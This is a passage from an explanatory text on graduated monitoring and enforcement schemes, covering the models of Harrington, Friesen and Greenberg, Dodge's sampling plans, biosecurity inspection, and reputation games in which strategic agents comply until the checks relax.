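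Both models fit Harrington's observations, but so do simpler explanations, such as firms complying because they are honest or because their customers care about pollution. Low fines and high compliance alone therefore don't show that a regulator is using leverage.

### Laboratory tests of the two-group scheme

In an experiment, researchers can set the compliance cost and record every violation, including those that inspectors miss. Cason and Gangadharan recruited 114 students at Purdue University, who each made 61 decisions across seven treatments. After each period, the current treatment had a 90% chance of continuing, to represent a discount factor of 0.9. The audit rates and fines were the same as in the example, while the compliance cost and the chance of return varied.

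The table compares the violation rates that the model predicts with those that Cason and Gangadharan observed.

| Compliance cost | Chance of return after a pass | Good group: predicted | Good group: observed | Watched group: predicted | Watched group: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 90% | 100% | 89% | 0% | 37% |
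| 375 | 90% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 81% |

In the treatment that matches the worked example, with a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, participants complied 11% of the time in the good group and 63% in the watched group. Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, ran a similar treatment that called the choices "Option A" and "Option B" instead of complying and violating. Compliance was 12% in the good group and 75% in the watched group, so the moral wording seems to have made little difference.

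The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but people responded much less sharply than it predicts. With a compliance cost of 200, cutting the chance of return from 90% to 10% should have raised violations in the watched group from 0% to 100%, but they rose from 37% to 49%. With a cost of 375, the same cut should have had no effect, but violations rose from 64% to 81%.

Cason and Gangadharan explain this with bounded rationality, meaning that people tend to choose better options but make mistakes, especially when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. In their model, the probability of choosing a policy is proportional to exp(U/μ), where U is the policy's expected payoff and μ measures how random the choices are. For an agent in the watched group with a compliance cost of 100 and a 10% chance of return, the expected payoff is about 3,125 for complying only when watched,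 3,000 for always complying, and 2,500 for never complying. With their estimate of μ = 976, the formula gives a 22% probability of never complying, which matches the 22% violation rate among participants in that position.

The formula also accounts for much of the odd result at a cost of 375. When the chance of return is 90%, never complying is worth only about 4% more than complying when watched, so it isn't surprising that many participants chose the latter. Choices became less random with experience, as μ fell from 1,144 in the first four treatments a participant played to 747 in the last three. Cason and Gangadharan also tested whether risk aversion could explain the extra compliance, and found no evidence that it did.

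The version of Harrington's scheme with the fewest inspections makes complying only slightly better than violating for agents in the watched group. By Cason and Gangadharan's estimate, real agents would then comply only about half the time. An inspector therefore needs to inspect more than this minimum, to allow for agents' mistakes as well as for uncertainty about what they gain from violating.

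Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time, so none behaved like an agent with a fixed disposition. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to incentives when they are paid to minimise costs. It can't show how a graduated scheme would treat a mixture of honest and strategic agents.

Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment by Alm and colleagues that used the record differently. A taxpayer whom a random audit caught cheating was then certain to be audited for either later periods or earlier ones. Compliance was lower when the extra audits covered later periods, because participants could cheat until an audit caught them and then report honestly until the extra audits ended. This strategy didn't protect them from audits of earlier periods. But an inspector can audit earlier periods only if there is evidence of past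 behaviour, which tax returns provide but a factory's emissions often don't leave.

### A last group with no way out

Members of Harrington's watched group can always leave it. Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) includes a group that taxpayers can never leave. The first of its three groups is small and has a moderate audit rate. A taxpayer caught cheating in an audit there moves to the second group, which is large and has a low audit rate. From there, a taxpayer whom an audit finds honest returns to the first group, while one caught cheating moves to the third, where the tax authority audits everyone in every period.

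The scheme audits the second group less than the first, even though everyone in the second group has already failed an audit. A low rate is enough to deter cheating there because the penalty for another failure is so severe, and it also keeps honest taxpayers in the group longer. In equilibrium, taxpayers cheat in the first group and comply in the second, and the third stays empty. Greenberg showed that such a scheme can reduce evasion to any level above zero within any given enforcement budget, if taxpayers care enough about the future.

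That condition can be hard to meet. Suppose complying costs 200, every fine is 300, and the audit rates in the first, second and third groups are 50%, 5% and 100%. A taxpayer who follows the equilibrium spends two periods in the first group for every 20 in the second, so compliance is about 91% and the average audit rate is only 9%. A constant rate would have to be 67% to deter the same taxpayer. However, a taxpayer moved to the third group loses only the chance to cheat in the first, where cheating saves an average of 50 per period. This loss deters cheating in the second group when δ = 0.999, but not when δ = 0.99 or at the running example's 0.9.

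Greenberg's scheme also fails if audits sometimes find violations that didn't happen. If one audit in a hundred wrongly fails an honest taxpayer, someone in the second group has a one-in-2,000 chance each period of being wrongly moved to the third. Nobody ever leaves the third group, so, as Cason and Gangadharan note, everyone eventually ends up there and the inspector has to check everyone in every period. Harrington's scheme can cope with occasional errors because an agent that loses its place in the good group by mistake can earn it back.

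### Random recall to the watched group

Friesen asked which two-group scheme achieves a given compliance rate with the fewest inspections. Her solution keeps Harrington's rule for leaving the watched group but changes the rule for entering it. The inspector never checks agents in the good group, but moves them to the watched group at random, regardless of their behaviour. An agent that passes an inspection in the watched group returns to the good group at once.

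The agent violates whenever it is in the good group, as in Harrington's scheme. Inspections of the good group are useful in that scheme only because they move agents into the watched group, and random recall does this without inspections. Returning agents to the good group as soon as they pass an inspection also makes the reward for complying as large as possible, so the inspector can check the watched group less often.

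For a compliance cost of 200, a maximum fine of 300 and δ = 0.9, Friesen's formulas give the following average audit rates across both groups. The second column is for an inspector that permanently watches a fixed share of agents, just often enough to deter them, and ignores the rest.

| Share of periods in which agents comply | Fixed watched group | Harrington's scheme | Friesen's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
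| 25% | 17% | 12% | 7% |
| 50% | 33% | 27% | 19% |
| 90% | 60% | 58% | not possible |
| 100% | 67% | 67% | not possible |

These figures are for the version of each scheme that uses the fewest inspections. Cason and Gangadharan did not choose the settings in their experiment to minimise inspections, and those settings need an average audit rate of 29% for 31% compliance. A fixed watched group could achieve the same compliance with an average audit rate of about 21%.

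The savings shrink as the compliance target rises, because the reward for complying in the watched group is time in the good group, where the agent can violate. An inspector that wants 90% compliance can offer little of that time. With these numbers, Friesen's scheme can achieve at most about 68% compliance, which it does when the inspector recalls every agent after a single period in the good group. For full compliance, the average fine in the good group has to be as large as the compliance cost, so dividing agents into groups saves nothing.

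This is a serious limitation of graduated monitoring. A pollution regulator may accept a firm that complies half the time, but an inspector of nuclear material would not. Friesen suggests that regulators will want compliance close to 100% for toxic substances and may accept less where a violation does less harm.

Friesen's scheme had a smaller advantage over Harrington's in the laboratory than in theory. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Neither was better on every measure, and the inspector faced a trade-off between more compliance and fewer inspections.

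### Agents with different compliance costs

The calculations so far assume that all agents have the same compliance cost and that the inspector knows it. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results do not necessarily hold without these assumptions.

Suppose that in the worked example half the firms have a compliance cost of 200 and the other half 400, and the inspector can't tell which is which. The high-cost firms are above the limit of 352.5, so they never comply. Once an inspection catches one of them in the good group, it moves to the watched group and stays there permanently. High-cost firms eventually make up about three quarters of the watched group and receive 63% of all inspections. Those inspections bring in fines but no compliance. Compliance across all firms falls to 15%.

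The inspector could raise the fine, if the law allows it, or check the watched group more often. Both changes affect every firm in that group, including those that already comply. For example, raising the watched group's inspection rate to 60% would make the firms with a cost of 400 comply when watched. But the firms that already comply when watched would pass inspections sooner and spend more time violating in the good group.

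Harford and Harrington pointed out in 1991 that even when all firms are known to have the same cost, they end up controlling pollution by different amounts, depending on which group they are in. If each further cut in pollution costs more than the last, it would be cheaper for all of them to make moderate cuts than for some to make large cuts and others none. Their remedy was to adjust the pollution standard together with the enforcement scheme.

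Later models use more information than whether a firm passed its last inspection. In *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, Coria and Zhang (2015) assign firms to groups based partly on whether they have adopted cleaner technology. This encourages adoption and so raises the share of firms that pollute and violate less. In *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity*, Liu and Neilson (2013) give the inspector a fixed number of inspections and place the inspected firms with the highest emissions in the watched group. Firms then compete to stay out of it, which adds to the leverage. In their simulations, about two thirds of inspections should go to the watched group, but other splits can still do better than a constant audit rate.

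Evidence from US regulation suggests that leverage matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't settle where sanctions should fall. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated a model of air-pollution enforcement in which the regulator designates some plants "high priority violators". They found that fines and the designation itself are very costly to most plants, and that ignoring plants' records in enforcement would greatly increase both pollution and the number of high priority violators.

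Shimshack and Ward (2018) studied enforcement of the Clean Water Act and found that an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. The threat takes fewer resources to maintain against infrequent violators because regulators seldom have to carry it out, not because these violators are more responsive to it. Harrington's fine of 300 has the same advantage as long as every firm in the watched group complies, but loses it when the group fills up with firms that would rather pay.

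## Behaving well until the checks relax

Harrington's firms violate in the good group because the only consequence of demotion is closer monitoring. An agent that values graduated status for other reasons has more to lose, and may keep complying after graduation. If it doesn't have enough to lose, its best option is the waiting strategy, violating from graduation until an inspection catches it.

### The compliance condition after graduation

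Suppose a graduate that fails an inspection pays the penalty F and loses its status for good from the next period on. A violation brings it g now. With probability *a*, an inspection catches the violation, which costs the agent F at once and v in every later period. Counted from today, the lost status is worth δv + δ²v + … = δv/(1 − δ). The agent therefore complies only if

g ≤ a × (F + δv/(1 − δ))

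In the running example, the lost status is worth 0.9 × 5/0.1 = 45, so an agent that fails an inspection loses 85 in total. The residual audit rate has to be at least 10/85, or about 11.8%, compared with 25% when the agent risks only the penalty. A more valuable status would lower the threshold further, but never to zero, because an agent that nobody inspects can't lose its status.

The condition compares a single violation with complying, but it also covers agents that plan to violate repeatedly. The agent faces the same choice each time, so if one violation isn't worth the risk, later ones aren't either. At a residual rate of 5%, every violation is worth the risk. A graduate that violates until an inspection catches it can expect a total of (5 + 10 − 2)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 90, while one that always complies gets 50. On average, the violator commits 20 violations and the inspector catches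 only the last.

Permanent loss of status is harsh and, as with the last group in Greenberg's scheme, hurts honest agents if inspections sometimes fail them by mistake. The inspector can instead suspend the agent for a fixed number of periods, but this reduces the penalty for failing an inspection, so the inspector needs to audit more often.

| Status returns after | Value of the lost status | Lowest audit rate that deters |
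|---|---|---|
| No suspension | 0 | 25% |
| 1 period | 4.5 | 22.5% |
| 5 periods | 18.4 | 17.1% |
| 10 periods | 29.3 | 14.4% |
| 20 periods | 39.5 | 12.6% |
| Never | 45 | 11.8% |

Because the agent discounts the future, the early periods of a suspension matter most to it. A ten-period suspension reduces its payoff by about two thirds as much as permanent demotion would. An inspector worried about mistakes can therefore use suspensions instead of permanent demotion and keep most of the deterrent.

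The threshold depends on numbers that the inspector usually has to guess. A residual rate of 5% would be enough only if status were worth about 18 per period to the agent instead of 5. Graduation may also give the agent access to more valuable opportunities, and if g rises from 10 to 20, the threshold doubles to 23.5%. If a single violation brings the agent more than 85, no audit rate can deter it, because the agent would lose only 85 even if detection were certain. An agent about to leave the scheme has no future status to lose, so its threshold goes back up to 25%.

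The agent's decision also depends on how often it expects to be audited. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models firms that don't know whether their inspector can audit at more than a low, fixed rate. Each period without an audit increases their suspicion that it can't. The paper's central result is that a run of periods without an audit can lead every strategic firm to violate, even though every inspector that has a choice is making its maximum effort.

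The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose a graduate thinks there is a 90% chance that the inspector audits at a rate of 15% and a 10% chance that it can manage only 2%. The graduate then expects an audit rate of 13.7%, which is enough to deter it. After eight periods without an audit, its estimate has fallen to 11.7%, just below the threshold, and violating becomes worthwhile. An inspector that does audit at 15% will go eight periods in a row without auditing an agent about 27% of the time. A residual rate close to the threshold can therefore stop deterring an agent unless the agent has other evidence that the inspector is still working, such as news of other agents' audits.

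### Why a longer trial does not deter waiting

Lengthening the trial may not deter the waiting strategy. Suppose every newcomer must pass 20 periods of full inspection, after which the inspector stops checking. A graduate can then violate for ever without risk, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 at graduation, on top of the value of its status. Discounted over the 20 periods, this is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12.2 to a newcomer. In the running example, the agent loses nothing by complying during the trial, so waiting is still better than never violating.

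With a trial of 40 periods, the prospect is worth only 1.5 to a newcomer, but it's still positive. After graduating, the agent can gain the full 100, however long the trial was. A longer trial delays the violations, which may be valuable in itself, but it doesn't prevent them.

A trial can be costly for the agent, for example because of fees and delays. A long enough trial would then keep out agents that plan to wait until the checks relax and then violate, but it would keep out honest agents first. Suppose each trial period costs the agent 1, so that 20 periods cost about 8.8 after discounting. An honest newcomer expects only the value of status, which is worth 50 at graduation and 6.1 at the start of the trial, so it doesn't apply. A newcomer that plans to violate once unchecked expects 150 at graduation, or 18.2 at the start, so it applies.

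The prospect of unchecked violations also gives an agent a strong reason to keep its trial record clean. Suppose an agent is in the last period of its trial, and a single failure would end its chances of graduating. If it expects to comply after graduation, deterring a violation now takes an audit rate of at least 11.8%. If it expects to violate unchecked after graduation, it has more to lose, and a rate of 10/(40 + 0.9 × 150), or 5.7%, is enough.

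A longer trial does help deter violations if demoted agents have to repeat it. The trial length is then the suspension length in the table above. Extending it from 5 periods to 20 lowers the required residual audit rate from 17.1% to 12.6%. But this works only if the inspector keeps checking after graduation, since otherwise no agent has to repeat the trial.

### Dodge's plan and a supplier that has read it

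Dodge's sampling plan for production lines is a graduated scheme without fines. The trial ends after *i* good items in a row, and inspectors then sample a random fraction *f*. Dodge assumed statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others.

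The table compares three suppliers in statistical control with one that sends only good items during full inspection and only bad items during sampling. In all four cases, *i* = 50, *f* = 10%, and inspectors replace every defective item they find.

| Supplier | Share of items inspected | Share of outgoing items that are defective |
|---|---|---|
| Steady defect rate of 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| Steady defect rate of 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
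| Steady defect rate of 10% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Bad whenever sampling starts | 85% | 15% |

With a steady process, at most about 2.2% of the items that leave are bad, because more frequent defects keep it under full inspection. The strategic supplier gets an average of nine bad items out before inspectors catch one, then sends 50 good ones to requalify. Nine of every 60 items that leave are therefore bad, or 15%, and inspectors check the other 51.

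In general, the strategic supplier's share of bad items is (1 − f)/(1 + fi). This is the highest share that any sequence of good and bad items can produce, which is the cap Lieberman proved. To lower the cap to 2.2%, the inspector would have to require about 400 good items in a row instead of 50, or sample about 47% of items instead of 10%.

White (1965) calculated worst cases for a large class of similar plans by letting "Nature" choose the quality of the items without restriction. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes this Nature as an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and reports that the worst case is often criticized as unrealistic.

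That criticism is fair for a machine, but a supplier can reach 15% without being omniscient. It only has to know whether the inspector is checking everything or sampling, which it can work out by counting its own inspections. A supplier that could also predict which items the inspector will sample would do far better. Hryniewicz lists checking every tenth item as an accepted way to sample 10% of production. Against that method, a supplier could make nine items in ten bad without ever failing an inspection.

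Returning to full inspection after a single defect is disruptive when most defects are accidents, so in 1951 Dodge and his colleague Torrey published two plans that were more forgiving. Under CSP-2, full inspection resumes only if inspectors find a second defective item among the next *i* that they sample. CSP-3 adds a check of the four items that follow the first defect. Both plans also help a strategic supplier. Under CSP-2, it can get 18 bad items out for every 70 it sends, or 26%. Under CSP-3, it sends four good items after inspectors catch its first defect and then resumes sending bad ones, which gets 18 bad items out for every 74 it sends, or 24%.

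In one plan that Derman and colleagues studied, the inspector picks one item at random from each batch of ten and, if it is bad, checks the rest of the batch before going back to full inspection. A supplier that fills a batch with bad items gets none of them through, because whichever item the inspector picks will be bad. Its best response is to put three bad items in each batch. Bad items that get through then make up 8.4% of everything it sends, compared with 15% without the extra checks. These checks add little work because they happen only after a failure, but the inspector has to be able to get the rest of the batch back.

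All these figures assume that an inspection never misses a bad item. Barnes, Hood and Giannini, in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*, found that design rules based on this assumption may not reduce risk when inspections miss some bad items. If inspectors in the example missed half of the bad items they checked, the supplier would get an average of 19 bad items through before its first failure, and its share of bad items would rise to at least 27%.

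### Importers who respond to the plan

The worst case shows how much damage a supplier could do under Dodge's plan, but a real supplier cares about profit, so it weighs what it would save by sending bad items against what it would lose by failing inspections. Rossiter and Hester added both to the analysis in their 2017 paper, *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives*. They modelled an importer whose goods may carry pests or diseases, and a regulator that commits in advance to one of Dodge's three plans. Australia uses a version of CSP-3 for some plant products.

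The importer controls contamination in two ways. Before trading starts, it makes a permanent investment in technology that sets the baseline risk for every consignment. It also chooses how much to spend on cleaning consignments, and it can spend different amounts under full inspection and under sampling. The probability of contamination is b × exp(−25x), where *b* is the baseline risk and *x* is the spending on cleaning as a share of revenue. Spending 5% of revenue cuts the probability by about 71%.

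Each consignment brings the importer revenue of 1. Each inspection costs the importer 0.3, and treating a consignment that fails costs another 0.8. The regulator loses 0.05 for each inspection and 1.2 for each contaminated consignment that enters the country. Its inspections miss 5% of contaminated consignments. Rossiter and Hester simulated 2,000 consignments, representing 20 years of trade, and searched for the importer's most profitable response to each plan. They tried values of *i* from 6 to 14 and *f* from 10% to 50%.

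When *f* was low, the importer followed the waiting strategy, cleaning thoroughly under full inspection and then cutting its spending on cleaning, often to zero, once sampling began. A higher *i* made failure more costly and reduced contamination somewhat, but wasn't enough on its own. The best plan for the regulator was Dodge's original one with *i* = 14 and *f* = 50%, which did better than inspecting everything. These were the highest values Rossiter and Hester tried, so a stricter plan might have done even better.

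At high values of *f*, the importer's consignments were cleaner than under permanent full inspection, both before and after sampling began. An importer that is inspected every time gains only lower treatment costs from a good record. Under a graduated plan, a good record also saves it the cost of many inspections, so it will pay for extra cleaning to keep that advantage. Relaxing the checks moderately can therefore improve behaviour, but going too far encourages the waiting strategy.

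Rossiter and Hester then changed the assumptions one at a time.

| Change from the main case | Result for the regulator |
|---|---|
| Permanent technology costs a quarter as much | Many plans beat full inspection, some with *f* as low as 20% |
| Cleaning each consignment is much less effective | Full inspection is best |
| An inspection costs the importer 0.1 instead of 0.3 | Full inspection is best |
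| Treatment costs the importer 1.5 instead of 0.8 | The best plan is nearly 25% better than full inspection |
| An inspection costs the regulator 0.2 instead of 0.05 | Full inspection is worst, and *f* = 20% is best |
| A contaminated consignment costs the regulator 3 instead of 1.2 | Full inspection is best |

The first row is the most useful for designing a scheme. An importer that has invested in cleaner production can't easily reverse that when sampling begins. Its consignments stay clean after graduation, so the trial is a reasonable guide to what follows. An importer that decides whether to clean each consignment can stop as soon as the checks relax. Rossiter and Hester conclude that graduated inspection best suits goods for which importers can build low-cost protection into the production process, inspections or failures are expensive for the importer, and contamination does little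 harm relative to the cost of inspecting. In their model, the regulator should inspect everything if the harm from a contaminated consignment is more than about 48 times the cost of an inspection.

The second row shows why the amount of cheating alone is a poor measure of a plan. When cleaning individual consignments is less effective, the importer relies more on permanent technology, and its behaviour changes less when sampling begins. But full inspection is still better for the regulator than any of the plans.

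These results assume that the regulator knows the importer's costs, which it usually doesn't. Importers of the same product also differ from one another. *Harnessing enforcement leverage at the border to minimize biological risk*, by Epanchin-Niell, Liebhold and their co-authors, models the trade in live plants and animals, allowing for these differences and for imperfect inspections. It estimates that targeting inspections by exporters' records lets infested shipments through at a rate one fifth lower than spreading inspections evenly does.

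### Trusters and defectors who wait

An inspector can also learn from experience how far to relax. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) studied this in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more. Pairs of players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for about 50 rounds. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Finding out what the other player did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25.

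Two of the strategies, always cooperating and always defecting, involve no checking. A third, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so it has to check every round, which lowers its payoff. The truster also begins with tit-for-tat, but once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold θ, it cooperates every round and checks only with probability *p*. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. The fifth strategy, designed to exploit the truster, cooperates until the threshold is reached and then always defects.

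This waiting defector keeps exploiting the truster until the first check. In a game of *r* rounds, the expected number of rounds is (1 − (1 − p)^(r−θ))/p, including the round in which the truster finds out. With 50 rounds and θ = 3, this comes to about 4 rounds if the truster checks 25% of the time and about 21 if it checks 4% of the time. The model's formulas give these total payoffs:

| | p = 25% | p = 4% |
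|---|---|---|
| Truster paired with a truster | 46 | 49 |
| Waiting defector paired with a truster | 10 | 45 |
| Truster paired with a waiting defector | −13 | −26 |
| Waiting defector paired with a waiting defector | 2 | 2 |

The model has no fines, so a defector caught by a check loses only future cooperation. That loss makes waiting to defect unprofitable against a truster who checks 25% of the time, and barely unprofitable at 4%. If trusters check less than about 3.5% of the time, a player who meets only trusters does better by waiting and then defecting than by being a truster.

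Trusters can lose out well before that point because defectors also reduce their payoffs. In a population that is half trusters and half waiting defectors, trusters earn an average of 17 and defectors 6 when *p* is 25%. At 4%, trusters earn 12 and defectors 24, so players will tend to copy the defectors. The two strategies do equally well when *p* is about 8%. Infrequent checks that are safe when there are few waiting defectors can therefore do serious harm when there are many.

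Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with all five strategies. Trusters were most common when checks were free or had a moderate cost, up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat quickly became rare as the cost rose, because it checks every round, and at high costs most players always defected. Trusters did best at an intermediate *p*, since frequent checks add unnecessary cost and rare ones let others exploit them. When trusters checked too rarely, tit-for-tat won if the cost of a check was low, the waiting defector won if it was moderate, and constant defection won if it was high. In the low-cost case, adding the trust-based strategies reduced cooperation.

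The length of the relationship and the stakes also mattered. When games lasted only 20 rounds and stakes were 1,000 times higher, waiting defectors were by far the most common type and trusters almost disappeared. Han and colleagues attribute this to the large gain from the first defection after trust begins, since a short relationship leaves little time to offset it. In longer games, trusters remained the most common type even at high stakes. The compliance condition similarly implies that an inspector needs to check more when g is large or the future is short.

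In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and their co-authors extended the model to games with a weaker temptation to defect, and to players who sometimes defect or cooperate by mistake. Checking less often has an advantage when players make mistakes. Suppose a cooperative partner defects by accident in 2% of rounds. Over the 47 rounds after the threshold, a tit-for-tat player has a 61% chance of seeing at least one accidental defection, which can set off a long series of retaliation. The chance is 21% for a truster who checks 25% of the time, and 4% for one who checks 4% of the time.

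In the simulations, trusters increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma most when players made mistakes in about 2–3% of rounds. Reducing *p* from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation in that game but raised it in the two games with less conflict: the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator, and the snowdrift game, where it is the best response to a defector. Even when checking rarely has the advantage of overlooking accidents, how far an inspector can safely relax depends on how tempting violations are.

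Some of the model's assumptions favour the waiting defector and others work against it. The defector knows θ exactly, which Han and colleagues call the worst case for trusters. They suggest that trusters keep their threshold secret, although an inspector that has to publish its rules can't. But a truster who catches a defector never trusts it again. Perret and colleagues note that letting players regain trust could support more cooperation in the long run, but could also help defectors who exploit trust, rebuild it and exploit it again. Such defectors would have to cooperate for a long time between attempts, like Dodge's supplier sending 50 good items to requalify.

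Both θ and *p* are also fixed, so trusters can't evolve to check more often when waiting defectors spread. Han and colleagues found similar results with thresholds of 5 and 10. These results fit the conclusion that a longer trial alone does little to deter waiting.

*Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of trust to people who use AI systems and the companies that develop them. Users can check every time, check occasionally once they trust a developer, or never check. They can also refuse to use the systems, or stop using them after bad experiences and check occasionally for improvement. Each developer always makes either safe or unsafe systems, so none can wait for an individual user to relax their checks and then switch from safe systems to unsafe ones.

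A similar pattern can still appear across the population as developers copy whichever approach is more profitable. In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe development was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When the cost of checking was low, developers made safe systems anyway, because users who checked would abandon unsafe ones. At a higher cost, behaviour cycled. Users stopped checking because the systems were safe, so developers cut back on safety, and vigilant users then became more common again. When the cost was higher still, vigilance didn't return, and most users ended up refusing to use the systems.

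## What a clean record proves, and how a trial can prove more

An agent that finishes its trial without a failure may be honest, or it may be waiting for the checks to relax. How well the record distinguishes the two depends on what a strategic agent would have done during the trial.

Suppose half of all newcomers are honest and never violate, the other half are strategic, and the inspector checks every period. If strategic agents violate in 10% of periods even while being checked, one of them has a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of completing 20 clean periods, while an honest agent is certain to complete them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent with this record is strategic is 0.12/(1 + 0.12), or about 11%. If strategic agents never violate while being checked, both types are certain to complete the 20 clean periods, and the chance stays at 50%.

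| How often strategic agents slip under watch | Chance of being strategic after 5 clean periods | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of periods | 37% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 1% of periods | 49% | 45% | 27% |
| Never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is a case of pooling, where different types act alike, so their behaviour doesn't show which type they are. The inspector ends the trial with the estimate it started with. If it had good reason to think that 90% of newcomers were honest, it can still think so. The opposite case is separation, where types act differently and so reveal themselves.

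The decision to relax monitoring depends on whether strategic agents slip during the trial. In the running example, an inspection is worthwhile if the chance of finding a violation is above c/R = 10%. Suppose strategic agents violate in every period once they graduate. If they slip 10% of the time during the trial, the chance that a graduate is strategic drops just below 10% after 21 clean periods, and inspecting it is no longer worthwhile. If they never slip, inspecting a new graduate still brings an average net gain of 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8, however long the trial was.

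Pooling also makes failures uninformative. Suppose honest agents fail 1% of inspections by accident. If strategic agents fail 10%, a single failure raises the chance that an agent is strategic from 50% to 91%. But if strategic agents take as much care as honest ones while the inspector is watching, they also fail 1%, and a failure leaves the chance at 50%.

A clean record under light checks can be better evidence than one under checks in every period. If the inspector checks 5% of periods and strategic agents violate in all of them, a strategic agent has a 36% chance of getting through 20 periods without a failure. The chance that an agent with a clean record is strategic falls to 26%. The inspector carries out one inspection on average instead of 20, and learns more than it would from any number of inspections that every agent was sure to pass.

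### Honest work until the last few tasks

Economists have studied this kind of imitation since the early 1980s, starting from a puzzle that Reinhard Selten posed about a chain store. The store faces a possible rival in each of several towns, one after another. When a rival enters, fighting it costs the store more than giving way. In the last town the store has no later rivals to deter, so it gives way. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, as it did with the months before the internet provider's last, so every rival enters. Yet a real firm would probably fight early rivals to scare off later ones.

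Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the puzzle by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. A weak store then fights too, because giving way once would prove it weak and bring in every later rival. In their example, a rival gains 0.5 if the store gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights. If rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store is strong, they stay out until only three towns are left. Even if they put the chance at one in a thousand, they stay out while more than ten towns remain.

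The same mathematics applies to an agent that wants a client's trust. Suppose a client has 100 tasks to delegate. She gains 1 if the agent does a task honestly and loses 1 if it cheats, so she delegates when she thinks the chance of honest work is above 50%. The agent gets 1 for honest work, 2 for cheating, and nothing if she does not delegate. She sees the result of each task, and neither side discounts the future. One agent in ten is honest and the rest are strategic. The table shows how both sides play in an equilibrium while the client has delegated every task and the agent has never cheated.

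| Tasks left | Client's estimate that the agent is honest | Chance that she delegates | Chance that a strategic agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 5 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

After 96 honest tasks, the client is right to think there is still only a 10% chance that the agent is honest, because a strategic agent would also have behaved honestly to protect its future business. That incentive also made it reasonable to delegate all 96 tasks. The record was a good guide to the next task as long as the agent's incentives stayed the same, but graduation changes them. If graduation removes the checks, a strategic agent can cheat without losing future business, which it could otherwise do only on the last task.

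Impatient agents are easier to identify. An agent that values the next task's payoff at less than half of today's would cheat on the first task, because it prefers a payoff of 2 now to 1 now and 2 next time, so one clean task rules it out. Kreps and Wilson similarly found that a weak store gives in to the first challenge if it discounts the future heavily enough.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently showed that fighting early rivals can be rational even when each fight loses money. Kreps and Wilson also credit Milgrom with the observation that the store may keep pretending to be strong even if every rival knows that it is weak, provided the rivals aren't sure that the others know. An agent that deals with several inspectors could have the same reason to keep its record clean, even if each of them privately considers it strategic.

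### Waiting for a prize worth taking

Imitation can end for reasons other than the number of tasks left. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed how a person decides whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. An enemy can gain by first acting as a friend and then exploiting the resulting reputation. In one of Sobel's models, the stakes vary randomly from period to period, as Hua and Watson (2022) explain in *Starting small in project choice*.

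Suppose each period has a 10% chance of being high-stakes. Betrayal gains an enemy 100 in a high-stakes period and 10 in any other, and it ends the relationship. With δ = 0.9, waiting for a high-stakes period is worth about 47 to the enemy, so it never betrays for 10. It behaves well for nine periods on average, then betrays in the first high-stakes period.

An inspector therefore learns nothing about this enemy from good behaviour in low-stakes periods, even 30 in a row. Good behaviour in one high-stakes period rules it out, unless it expects an even larger prize later. The inspector should ask how much the agent could have gained by violating at each point in its record. A long clean record on routine work is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when much more is at stake.

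### Why a good reputation pays, and why it fades

Reputation can also be a reason to trust an agent, even one known to act strategically. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that a sufficiently patient player can secure almost the payoff it would get from a binding commitment, as long as others see some chance that it is committed.

Suppose the internet provider, which earns 2 from a satisfied customer but could earn 3 by cutting quality, gets a new customer each month. Everyone can see the quality it chose in earlier months, and customers start out thinking there is a 1% chance that it is committed to high quality. A customer refuses to buy only if she thinks the chance of high quality is 50% or less. If the provider then chooses high quality anyway, it has done something that she gave at most a 50% chance, but that a committed provider would certainly have done. Customers' estimate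 of the chance that it is committed therefore at least doubles. Six doublings raise the estimate from 1% to 64%, so if the provider keeps choosing high quality, at most six customers can refuse before all later ones buy.

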